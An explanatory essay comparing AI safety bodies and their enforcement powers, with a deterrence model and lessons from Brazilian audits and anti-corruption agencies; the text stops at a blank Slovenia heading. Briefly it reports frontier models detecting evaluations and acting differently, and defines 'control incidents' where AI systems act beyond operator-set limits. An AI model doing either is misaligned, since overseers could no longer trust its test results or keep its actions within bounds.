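# Designing AI safety agencies, and what they need from courts, auditors and legislatures

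## What an AI safety body is, and which ones exist

An AI safety body is a public body whose main task is to test, supervise or regulate advanced AI systems for severe risks. These risks include models helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting outside the limits their operators set. The companies involved are frontier developers, the few firms (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

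Governments began to create these bodies in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and the British and American governments each announced an institute. The European Union, Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea had done the same by the end of 2024. Before these bodies existed, public agencies oversaw AI only where it affected their existing work, such as data protection, consumer fraud or medical devices.

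States have decades of experience, though, in setting up specialised agencies to oversee powerful industries, such as drug regulators and bank supervisors. They have also run anti-corruption agencies for decades, which are permanent public bodies that prevent, investigate or prosecute corruption. Whoever designs an AI safety body faces much the same choices: what it may demand, where in government it sits, who can dismiss its head, who funds it, and who acts on its findings.

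The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is an example of a mature safety body. It crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards, according to an Associated Press story that La Nación ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Most AI safety bodies can run tests, but few can set standards that bind developers, and several depend on developers for access to the models they test.

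### Four kinds of body

Whether an AI safety body is called an "institute", "office", "center" or "agency" is a poor guide to whether companies have to cooperate with it. It is more useful to ask what happens when a developer refuses.

A testing institute advises the government and examines models with the developer's consent, often before release. Its staff run evaluations, which are sets of tasks and attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model. They report the results to the developer and usually to ministers, and may publish some of them. The developer can refuse access without penalty, and can release the model regardless of the results.

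A supervisor works under a law that requires developers, for instance, to write a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. It can demand information, and a developer that refuses breaks the law and risks a fine. Developers do not need permission to release a model.

A licensing authority decides whether a product may go on the market and can later take it off. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer must first present evidence of safety and efficacy, and the agency can later issue a recall, require new labelling or withdraw the authorisation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and rates the FDA's accountability "strong", the top grade on a four-point scale. It is doubtful how far this rating applies to frontier models. The FDA had authorised more than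 1,250 AI devices by early 2025, about three quarters of them in radiology. None was generative, and most are narrow systems whose performance reviewers can still check. Rost points out that recent frontier models can detect an evaluation and behave differently during it, which would make a licence based on that evaluation less reliable. The ratings are also one person's judgement, and Rost concedes that the sample cannot show whether oversight of the strongest systems is weak because of the systems or because the institutions around them are badly designed.

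No Western government licenses frontier models. China comes closest to licensing them. Providers of public chatbots there must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before launch, but that check is mostly about content.

A self-regulatory organisation writes and enforces rules for the industry that funds it, under a public regulator that can overrule it. The usual example is FINRA, which does this for American brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission, but AI has no such body yet.

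One body can be of more than one kind, and in practice supervisors also advise and test. No body of any kind can put its findings into effect alone. Courts decide whether an agency acted within its powers, and they make its orders and fines enforceable when a company resists. Auditors check facts that the agency or the public would otherwise have to take on trust. Private auditors examine companies, and state audit offices, such as the US Government Accountability Office or the UK National Audit Office, examine the agency itself. Legislatures write the agency's mandate, approve its budget, and call its head or the companies to answer questions. The US Congress is about to become more active here. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes several promises by incoming committee chairs to investigate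 technology companies, including AI developers.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain has the clearest example of a testing institute. Rishi Sunak's government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, building on a taskforce from earlier that year. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No act of Parliament underpins it, so ministers can rename it, change its remit or close it on their own authority. Its staff test frontier models before and after release, research how to make them safer, and advise the government. It has no power to compel anyone, so developers cooperate voluntarily.

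In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the institute's present name at the Munich Security Conference. Its new remit was to concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and it gained a team on criminal misuse that works with the Home Office. The remit no longer covered bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to test frontier models on the same voluntary terms.

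### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, which Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, announced in November 2023. She placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's laboratory for measurement and standards. In June 2025 her successor, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made it industry's main point of contact in government for testing and told it to examine demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, assess AI systems from rival countries, and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

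The third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), came in autumn 2026. In September, President Trump had signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The order does not require changes to existing regulations, contracts or grants, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, which covers a similar name change at the Pentagon. American official documents now use the term for AI in general, although in technical writing it means AI far beyond human ability.

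Under all three of its names, CAISI has been a testing institute with no power to compel developers. It gets access to models through agreements with developers, and it signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. In an order of June 2026, the White House asked for early access to models. Congress had not authorised the center by then, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published that draft bill for comment in the same week as the order. It would establish the center in law and task it with evaluating AI systems, monitoring progress and developing voluntary guidelines. That would make CAISI harder to abolish, but it would not make it a supervisor. The bill would separately require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the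 government.

One director of the center lasted only days in April 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported in July that his successor, Chris Fall, had left after three months. The head of NIST is now also the center's acting director. The Associated Press story in La Nación adds that CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems perform, and that Congress started asking why in August. Two former officials, who have left government and spoke anonymously, told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Some critics fear that this arrangement could let politics alter or mute findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

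CAISI still publishes guidance. In October 2026 it joined the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in issuing ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* highlights the guidance's new definition of a "control incident", in which an AI system takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator had set. The AI system is the source of the incident, rather than the target, as a computer system is in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. If an attacker tricked the agent into the action, the event doesn't count as a control incident, because somebody did instruct it. The guidance also covers near-misses. Definitions like this will matter if a legislature makes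 reporting compulsory, because somebody will have to decide which events count.

### The European AI Office

The EU's AI Office is, on paper, the strongest of these bodies. The European Commission created it by a decision of January 2024 inside its own directorate-general for digital policy, so the office has no separate legal existence. The AI Act, the EU regulation that entered into force in August 2024, gives the Commission sole power to supervise and enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models. The Commission exercises that power through the AI Office.

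Developers of such models have had duties under the act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, impose fines and, as a last resort, order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer doesn't need permission to launch a model, but must notify the Commission when one reaches the act's threshold for "systemic risk", which the act presumes above 10^25 operations of training computation. The office is therefore a supervisor that can also block a model after launch. Its enforcement powers are four months old, so there is little record of their use yet.

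### Spain's AESIA

The AI Act relies on national authorities beneath the AI Office, and Spain set one up early. Its government approved the statute of the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA) by royal decree in August 2023, before the act became law. The agency started work in A Coruña in 2024 and belongs to the Ministry for Digital Transformation and the Civil Service. Its statute empowers it to carry out the inspections and impose the sanctions that European law leaves to national authorities.

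Under the AI Act, AESIA supervises AI systems in use, such as software that sorts job applicants, and practices that the act bans outright, such as social scoring. As the act's duties take effect in stages, AESIA can compel companies that sell or use such systems in Spain to meet them, and European law provides for orders to take a dangerous system off the market. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models themselves, so a frontier developer will mostly deal with AESIA indirectly, through products built on its model. AESIA is a borderline case under the definition at the start of this section, because it is plainly an AI regulator but severe risks from the most capable models are a small part of its work.

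### South Korea's AI Safety Institute

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory under the Ministry of Science and ICT. It evaluates models, does research and represents the country among other AI safety institutes, but it cannot compel companies to do anything.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis and puts safety duties on developers of models above a threshold of training computation. The ministry enforces these duties, and the minister can investigate suspected breaches and order a company to correct them. The fines are small, at most 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars), and the ministry promised not to levy them for at least the first year. Korean law goes well beyond British law, although the two countries' institutes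 look similar. Separating testing from enforcement may help the testers stay on good terms with developers, but it also means that a worrying test result has to pass from the institute to the ministry before a company can be compelled to act.

### State offices in California, New York and Illinois

With no federal statute, American states have passed their own laws on frontier models and have mostly assigned existing offices to carry them out.

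Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that also handles earthquakes and wildfires. The attorney general can sue developers that do not comply for up to $1 million per violation. Together, the two offices supervise developers, though neither specializes in testing models.

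New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office for frontier AI in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office will receive developers' filings and report on them every year, while the attorney general will bring the cases. Of the state bodies, the office looks most like an AI safety body in the strict sense, because it will work only on frontier AI. It will also start inside a department with long experience of supervising rich companies. Illinois also has a frontier AI law.

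How long these state powers last depends partly on Congress. FedScoop reports that the Trahan and Obernolte draft would stop states from regulating the development of frontier models. States could still enforce generally applicable laws and regulate models after deployment. Displacing state law with federal law in this way is called preemption. The draft would remove binding state rules on developers, while the federal center it writes into law would continue to issue voluntary guidelines.

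### The Super Intelligence Force

The newest American body is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Days earlier, he had hosted AI executives at the White House and said that they had signed a voluntary accord on policing their own technology. The chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says he has been a corporate lawyer, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission and a federal prosecutor, and has no background in AI research. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management. The force answers to the president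 and his chief of staff.

The White House's AI task force has 120 days to report, counted from 15 October, when it adopted its charter at its first official meeting (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its deadline is therefore 12 February 2027. At the meeting, members commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". They discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

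Nothing public suggests that the force has powers of its own. Michael is to build a system through which developers would warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). One question in the charter is whether the law should require developers to use it. The leaders of the force have told companies that late notification "will not be tolerated", but Stan mentions no penalty. Any enforcement would come from agencies whose heads sit on the force. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that the group is to consider how the government can respond better to incidents under existing authorities. National Law Review reports that the Justice Department has set up its own task force to coordinate AI cases and act as its main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. This gives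 the force a way to communicate with prosecutors but no authority over them. No budget for the force is public.

Its most concrete output so far is a set of deadlines for AI companies. On 3 December members of the force met six signatories of the accord. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's account: by 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and by 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for internal controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The accord is voluntary, so missing a deadline breaks no law. The arrangement also falls short of a self-regulatory organisation, because each company hires its own auditor and no common body writes rules for all the companies.

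Representative Trahan has objected that the force lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress's authority. She has her own bill to promote, but she is right about the law, because the president can dissolve the force as easily as he announced it. Trump also asked it both to protect Americans' interests and to keep America in the lead on AI. It is better described as a coordinating committee than as an AI safety body, because its mandate is so wide and it may not last long.

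The table sets the bodies against the four kinds as they stand in December 2026.

| Body | Testing institute (by consent) | Supervisor | Licensing or blocking | Self-regulatory organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | No | No | No |
| US CAISI (now CAISSI) | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Advises, and can also evaluate without consent | Yes, for general-purpose models | No licence, but the Commission can order a model's withdrawal | No |
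| Spain's AESIA | Advises | Yes, for AI systems in use in Spain | No general licence, but European law provides for withdrawal orders against systems | No |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Yes | No, the ministry supervises | No | No |
| California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | No | Yes, through incident reports and lawsuits | No | No |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | No | Yes, from January 2027 | No | No |
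| US Super Intelligence Force | Advises the president, no known testing | No | No | No |

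## How a finding becomes a consequence

Most of the bodies in the table can find out that a developer has done something dangerous. Penalizing the developer or making it change course is harder, because other people have to act on the finding first, and any of them can fail to do so.

### One violation from start to end

In a hypothetical case, a developer promises in its safety plan to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. A competitor is about to launch, so the developer releases its own model with half of those tests unfinished. This breaks the law, which requires the developer to follow its plan.

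When a company skips a test, somebody outside it has to find out. The evidence is in the company's records, so detection depends on its employees, any outside auditor it has hired, and the agency's inspectors if the law lets them in. Incident reports won't help much, since skipping a test doesn't count as an incident unless something goes wrong.

The agency's head then decides whether to open a case based on what the agency knows. Whoever can dismiss the head or cut the agency's budget has some influence over that decision. The Commission makes this decision in the EU, the attorney general in California and the minister in South Korea.

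If the developer resists, judges decide the outcome, and the agency has to prove to them both its facts and its power to act. The European Commission can impose a fine and then defend it in the EU's Court of Justice, whereas California's attorney general has to persuade a court to impose one.

After the government wins in court, officials still have to collect the fine or check that the company has withdrawn the model. The government can settle for less, the legislature can change the law during the appeal, and the company may not have the money. While South Korea's grace period on fines lasts, no violation there leads to a fine, even if the country's testers find it.

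### The price of a violation

Write d for the probability that somebody detects the violation, a for the probability that the agency acts once it knows, c for the probability that its decision survives in court, and s for the probability that officials then carry out the sanction. The probability that the violation ends in a sanction is

p = d × a × c × s

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. So c is the agency's success rate in the cases it brings, which may be much higher than if it brought every case it could.

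The economist Gary Becker worked with a single p, the share of all offences that end in conviction. In an essay first published in 1968, Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. The simplest version is a company that cares only about its average financial result. If it gains G from the violation and pays a penalty F with probability p, it comes out ahead whenever G is greater than p × F. The penalty therefore deters only if

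F > G/p

Suppose detection has a probability of 0.4, action 0.5, survival in court 0.3 and carrying out the sanction 0.8. These numbers are invented. Then p = 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.048, so fewer than one violation in twenty leads to a sanction. If the early release is worth $50 million to the developer, the fine has to exceed $50 million divided by 0.048, or about $1.04 billion, to deter it. The table shows how much raising the probability at each step by 0.1 would change this.

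| Improvement | New p | Fine needed to outweigh a $50 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | $1.04 billion |
| Survival in court, 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.064 | $781 million |
| Detection, 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.060 | $833 million |
| Action by the agency, 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.058 | $868 million |
| Carrying out the sanction, 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.054 | $926 million |

Adding 0.1 to a step's probability helps most at the weakest step, because it raises 0.3 by a third but 0.8 by only an eighth. If any step has a probability of zero, improving the others achieves nothing. Where a government should spend its money also depends on cost, since adding 0.1 may cost far more in the courts than in the inspectorate. But a government that keeps hiring testers while its cases fail in court is probably spending on the wrong step.

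The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent reaches $1.04 billion only for a company with a turnover of about $35 billion. A company with a turnover of $5 billion faces a fine of at most $150 million. At these odds, its expected fine is at most $7.2 million, against a gain of $50 million. Such a company may worry more about the Commission's power to order its model off the market. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which at the same odds is an expected fine of $48,000.

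Higher fines may be a poor substitute for inspectors and lawyers, even though raising a fine costs nothing and, in the formula, doubling it has the same effect as doubling the probability of a sanction. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of the punishment, though he found no prominent theory that explained this. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) point out in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that nobody can pay more than they own, so when the right fine exceeds the offender's wealth, even the largest possible fine deters too little. Judges may also hesitate to uphold an enormous fine, in which case raising F lowers c.

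The penalty can also be based on the harm instead of the gain. Friedman (1981) quotes Richard Posner as saying that the best penalty is the social cost of the act divided by the probability of the penalty. Suppose the unfinished tests create a one in a thousand chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, and the fine should be about $2.08 billion, twice the figure based on the gain. The lower fine is enough to stop this developer, but an agency could set it only if it knew what the early release was worth, which the developer has every reason to hide. A fine based on harm instead requires an estimate of the chance and cost of a disaster, which would be very rough for severe AI risks.

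### What the formula leaves out

The table changes one step at a time and holds the others constant, but in real agencies the steps affect each other. An agency that expects to lose in court will drop cases before they get there, so weak courts lower a as well as c. Likewise, if survival in court rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and the agency responds by acting on 60% of the violations it knows about instead of 50%, p rises from 0.048 to about 0.077. That is an increase of 60%, while the table shows an increase of only a third.

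This makes an agency's record in court hard to interpret. An agency that pursues only the easiest tenth of the violations it knows about might win 90% of its cases. But with the other numbers unchanged, p would be about 0.029, well below the starting point. Anyone judging an AI safety body by its success rate also needs to know how many findings it did not pursue.

If inspectors send twice as many findings to the same number of lawyers, a smaller share will probably lead to action.

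Delay also weakens fines. Appeals against large fines can take years, and a company cares less about a bill in five years than about one today. If it discounts future money at 10% a year, the $1.04 billion fine would have to be about $1.68 billion in five years to have the same effect. For severe risks, a larger fine can't make up for the delay. If somebody has already used a model to make a pathogen, a judgment against the developer comes too late for the victims. It can only influence the next developer, and only if that developer expects to be around to pay. This is the main argument for powers that work before or soon after release, such as an order to withdraw a model.

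The formula also leaves out reputation, so it overstates the fine needed to deter a violation. Customers, investors and employees can punish a company as soon as they learn of a violation, without a court. Suppose exposure would cost the developer $100 million in lost business. If the chance of detection is 0.4 and every detected violation becomes public, the expected loss is $40 million. The fine then only has to outweigh the remaining $10 million of gain, so about $208 million would be enough instead of $1.04 billion. This only works if somebody publishes the finding. CAISI therefore weakened a deterrent it could have used without any legal powers when it decided to stop publishing its safety reports.

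Developers also act on their own estimate of the probability, which may be far from the true one. A new agency has no track record, so its first few cases could change those estimates considerably.

### Brazil's audit lottery

Nobody has run an experiment on these steps with AI companies. The best causal evidence comes from local government in Brazil, where mayors spend large sums of federal money with little supervision. In 2003 the federal government created a comptroller's office, the Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU), which began using a public lottery to choose which municipalities to audit. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spent a week or two in each town, checking the accounts and visiting sites to see whether the construction the town had paid for was done. In one town they found that a school had gone a year without its federally funded lunches. The CGU published its reports and sent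 them to prosecutors, the police, the local judiciary and the town's legislature. By February 2015 it had audited 1,949 municipalities, some of them more than once.

*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) uses audits from July 2006 to March 2013 to compare towns on their second audit with towns in the same state and lottery on their first. This comparison was possible because chance decided which towns had an earlier audit. Towns with an earlier audit had 7.9% fewer irregularities that the CGU had classed as moderate or severe corruption. Mismanagement, such as incorrectly completed documents, did not measurably change, so the audits don't seem to have worked by teaching officials the rules.

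The effect spread to towns the auditors had not visited. Each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5% in towns with a local AM radio station, but there was no sign of an effect in towns without local media. Avis and colleagues conclude that mayors were revising their beliefs about the risk of an audit, which was hard to work out because the number of lotteries varied from one to seven a year.

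An audit also made later legal action (either a police crackdown on corruption in the town or the conviction of its mayor) about 20% more likely. That came to roughly 30 extra actions on a base of 140. The version published in 2018 gives the same headline figures, 8% less corruption and 20% more legal action. The increase was largely concentrated in towns with a judiciary district, where it reached 35.4%. So audits by the same federal office led to legal action mainly where there were courts to take them up. But the lottery did not decide which towns had courts. Towns with courts tend to be larger, and that or another difference may explain part of the gap.

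The lottery alone cannot show how much of the fall in corruption came from fear of the law, so Avis and colleagues built a mathematical model of how mayors and voters behave and fitted it to 839 audits. In the model, 72% of the reduction comes from the threat of legal consequences, 28% from mayors' fear of losing votes, and almost none from voters replacing corrupt mayors with honest ones. The raw data are consistent with this, since second-term mayors, who could not run again, responded about as much as first-term mayors. But the margins of error on that comparison are wide, and the 72% depends heavily on the model. In a 2016 draft it was 94%. It seems safe to say that the legal threat caused much of the reduction, but the exact share is too uncertain to rely on.

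The model also indicates how large p can be in practice. Without an audit, a mayor with an average level of corruption had an estimated 9.8% chance of facing legal action during a four-year term. An audit raised that chance by 2.1 percentage points. Most of the corruption that auditors documented therefore seems to have had no legal consequence measurable in the study, but the small extra risk was apparently enough to change behaviour.

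Avis and colleagues then used the model to compare policies. Raising the probability of an audit by 10 percentage points, which roughly doubles it, cut corruption by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term mayors. Making the penalty 10% more sensitive to the amount stolen cut corruption by nearly 10% in both groups. By these estimates, a small increase in penalties does about as much as doubling audits, the opposite of what people with judicial experience told Becker. This is weak evidence against them, because the audit results are sensitive to what the model assumes about mayors' initial beliefs. The 2016 draft estimated that a 5% rise in legal and other non-electoral penalties would cut corruption by about 20%, which is roughly four times the penalty effect above for each percentage point.

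Another possibility is that mayors learned to hide corruption better. Avis and colleagues looked for signs of this, such as a move from embezzlement to rigged contracts or a shift of spending into sectors where corruption is harder to detect. They found none, but concede that they can't rule this out completely. It would be a more serious worry for AI, because a developer knows its own systems far better than any visiting inspector does.

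### Prosecutors and judges close at hand

Auditors in Brazil can't punish anyone. They send their reports to prosecutors, who decide whether to investigate further and whom to charge, and the courts can't open a case on their own. Fewer than half of municipalities have a prosecutor and a judge in town. The others share them with their neighbours, and the court usually sits in the district's most populous town.

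*Judicial Presence and Rent Extraction* (Litschig and Zamboni, 2019) estimates how a local court affects corruption by comparing towns in the same state with the same population, where one is the largest in its district and the other has a bigger neighbour. The largest town is about 74 percentage points more likely to have the court. If a town's rank affects corruption only through the court, the comparison shows the effect of having a judge and prosecutor nearby. The sample was 721 municipalities that the CGU had audited by June 2006, excluding those with more than 40,000 people and those that form a judicial district by themselves.

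Auditors found signs of waste or corruption in about 45% of their inspections. Having a court in town reduced that share by about a tenth, and the version published in 2024 has the same estimate. A local court had no effect on purely procedural faults, such as missing financial reports.

The whole reduction came from problems that residents could see, such as late or shoddy building work. Excessive payments and favouritism in awarding contracts, which usually take an audit to uncover, didn't fall measurably. Litschig and Zamboni suggest that residents found it easier to complain because having a local court shortened their trip to court by about 40 kilometres on average. If they are right, the presence of a prosecutor raises d as well as a. People are more likely to report what they see when they can reach somebody who can act on it, and that probably holds for an engineer at an AI company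 as well.

The court seems to have influenced only mayors who could still run for another term. If it had made convictions more likely, mayors in their last term should have been afraid too. Litschig and Zamboni therefore attribute the effect to detection and prosecution, which can make a mayor lose the next election even without a conviction.

This fits poorly with the finding by Avis and colleagues that mayors in both terms responded to audits. The studies cover different periods, which may explain the conflict, though neither study tests this. The audits in the judicial study ended in 2006, and convictions were very rare while they ran. Courts convicted fewer than 50 mayors of misconduct in 2004 and more than 400 in 2009, so mayors in the later study had more reason to fear conviction.

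The judicial study is the weaker of the two, and the direction of the effect it finds is more believable than the size. Its main comparison does not rely on a lottery, although it is supported by the finding that towns ranked second in their district did no better than towns ranked lower. Only four of its eight estimates for waste and corruption meet even a loose standard of statistical significance. When Litschig and Zamboni used other researchers' classifications of the audit findings, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant. An earlier version, *The effect of judicial institutions on local governance and corruption* (2007), found about 35% fewer offences per civil servant in places with a court.

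### From mayors to AI developers

The Brazilian programme had advantages that an AI safety body may lack. Its auditors could inspect the accounts and the building sites, and the offences were already defined in law. Prosecutors had guaranteed salaries, and nobody could fire them for bringing an unwelcome case. A mayor convicted of corruption could also lose office and go to prison for one to eight years. In contrast, the fines in the AI laws described so far fall mostly on companies, so an executive who decides to skip a test may pay nothing.

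Brazil has more than 5,500 municipalities, so the CGU had to sample them. There are few enough frontier developers for an agency to inspect them all, so a lottery among companies would make little sense. Choosing at random which models or test records to examine could still be useful, because a company that doesn't know what inspectors will ask for has to keep everything in order. Distance to a court hardly matters to a company with a large legal department. An AI safety body probably needs a prosecutor or government lawyer nearby who understands the evidence and has time for the case.

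The small size of the effect is a harder problem. Cutting corrupt acts by 8% saved an estimated 355,000 reais per municipality each year, a good return when the harm consists of many small thefts. But a single violation by an AI developer may cause severe harm, so an agency that prevented 8% of dangerous violations would leave most of the danger in place. Either the courts would have to deter AI developers much better than they deterred Brazilian mayors, or the agency would need the power to stop a release before it causes harm.

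## What the record of anti-corruption agencies shows

The auditors in Brazil could inspect and report, but any action after that depended on whether a prosecutor took up the case. Many governments have gone further and set up permanent anti-corruption agencies, some of which can wiretap, arrest and prosecute ministers. More than 150 countries had at least one by 2015. Most of these agencies have disappointed the people who campaigned for them, and researchers have spent decades working out why.

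Anti-corruption agencies are a useful comparison for AI safety bodies partly because of how they begin. De Sousa (2009), in *Anti-corruption agencies*, points out that governments often create them during a scandal, when the police and the courts appear to have failed. Nearly every politician supports the new agency at that point, but some agencies do not last long after the scandal has passed.

The people an anti-corruption agency investigates have the money and connections to attack it, and frontier developers would have the same means to attack an AI safety agency. Kuris (2014), in *From Underdogs to Watchdogs*, compared eight anti-corruption agencies in young democracies and found that all eight had met resistance, ranging from whispering campaigns to criminal charges against an agency's leaders. An agency that went after powerful people could be closed, but if it left them alone, it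 lost the public support it needed to survive.

The agencies in the five cases below differ in their powers and in the people they had to rely on. They are among the best documented, so they are not a representative sample.

### Hong Kong

In 1973 Peter Godber, a chief superintendent in the Hong Kong police, fled to Britain while his own force was investigating him for corruption. After public protests, the colonial governor, Murray MacLehose, moved corruption cases from the police to a new Independent Commission Against Corruption (ICAC), which opened in February 1974 and answered directly to him.

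ICAC could search premises and arrest suspects, and the law made it a crime for a civil servant to own more than he could explain by his salary. It also had departments for prevention and public education, and it grew to more than a thousand staff in a small territory. Government lawyers decide whether to prosecute, so ICAC depended on them and on the courts from the start. After Britain sent Godber back, government lawyers prosecuted him and a Hong Kong court jailed him in 1975. Committees of private citizens oversee the commission, and one of them reviews closed investigations to check that staff had good reasons for dropping them.

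In October 1977, police officers demonstrated against ICAC, and some forced their way into its offices. MacLehose responded with an amnesty for most offences committed before that year. ICAC had to drop many old cases but kept its powers. Hong Kong, once notorious for corruption, ranked 11th least corrupt in the world in Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index for 2020.

The governor mattered as much as the commission. He did not have to win elections or rely on the officers under investigation to stay in office. Schulz (2015), in *Anti-Corruption Agencies*, adds that the government also had an economic motive to control corrupt officials, because they threatened the growth on which political stability rested. Many governments later copied ICAC's powers but had no such reason to let an agency use them.

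### Indonesia

Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission (KPK) began work at the end of 2003 with more power than ICAC. It could tap phones, and it prosecuted its own cases in a specialised anti-corruption court. Its first commissioners spent almost a year recruiting and training staff before they announced a case, and the public grew impatient. After that the KPK won nearly every case it brought, including cases against governors and ministers, partly because of which cases it chose. It concentrated on bribery because a phone tap or a sting can prove a bribe, and it arguably avoided complicated frauds in which more was at stake.

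In 2009 the police arrested two KPK commissioners, Chandra Hamzah and Bibit Rianto, and charged them with extortion. The KPK's code of ethics required commissioners to log all their social meetings, and Kuris reports that these logs showed the charges were groundless. A Facebook protest quickly drew 1.2 million supporters, foreign diplomats lobbied the government, and the courts and eventually the president sided with the KPK. Police officials admitted fabricating evidence. Few people defended the chief commissioner, Antasari Azhar, when the police arrested him for murder. He had a history of breaking the code and hadn't logged his outside meetings.

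Ten years later, in September 2019, parliament succeeded in weakening the KPK by revising its law within a couple of weeks. Investigators now needed permission from a new supervisory board to tap phones, search buildings or seize evidence, and all staff had to become civil servants. Students protested across the country, but President Joko Widodo let the law stand. The Constitutional Court removed the requirement for the board's permission in 2021 and left most of the rest in place.

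That same year the KPK's own leaders dismissed 57 employees, including some of its best-known investigators, for failing a civics test they had to pass to become civil servants. In 2023 the police named the KPK's chairman, Firli Bahuri, as a suspect in an extortion case, and the president removed him. The KPK is weaker but still arrests senior officials, including a deputy minister in August 2025.

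*The relationship between anti-corruption agencies, robust enforcement and economic development* (Jenkins, Maslen and Bak, 2021) mentions a 2018 index of agencies' capacity, by a researcher named Gemperle, that ranked the KPK first in the world. Parliament curbed the commission a year later. The powers and resources that earned the KPK first place evidently did little to protect it from parliament, which could rewrite its law.

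### Ukraine

Ukraine assigned the investigation and prosecution of corruption to separate bodies. The National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU) has investigated senior officials since 2015, and the Specialised Anti-Corruption Prosecutor's Office (SAPO) takes its cases to court. Western governments and lenders pressed for both bodies after the 2014 revolution.

By July 2025 the two agencies were investigating people close to President Volodymyr Zelensky. On 21 July the security service and ordinary prosecutors searched the homes of NABU employees, alleging that some had links to Russia. The next day parliament voted to let the prosecutor general, whom the president nominates, take cases away from NABU and give orders to SAPO's prosecutors. Zelensky signed the law within hours and defended it as a way to clear out Russian influence.

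Thousands of people protested in Kyiv and other cities, although large protests had been rare since the Russian invasion of 2022. European officials warned that the law endangered Ukraine's application to join the EU. Zelensky then sent a bill restoring the agencies' independence to parliament, which passed it on 31 July by 331 votes to none.

In November NABU made public a 15-month investigation into kickbacks of about $100 million involving Energoatom, the state nuclear power company. It accused Timur Mindich, a former business partner of Zelensky, of organising the scheme. Mindich left the country shortly before the searches. Parliament dismissed two ministers, and Zelensky's chief of staff, Andriy Yermak, resigned after investigators searched his home. In January 2026 the agencies also accused Yulia Tymoshenko, an opposition leader and former prime minister, of offering bribes to members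 of parliament, which she denies. The July law would have allowed the prosecutor general to take over the Energoatom case before it became public.

Indonesians had also protested, but without success. A likely reason for the difference is that Ukraine's government needed European money and wanted to join the EU, which gave its foreign critics leverage that nobody had over Indonesia's government in 2019. The countries differ in many other ways, so two cases aren't enough to confirm this explanation.

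### Slovenia

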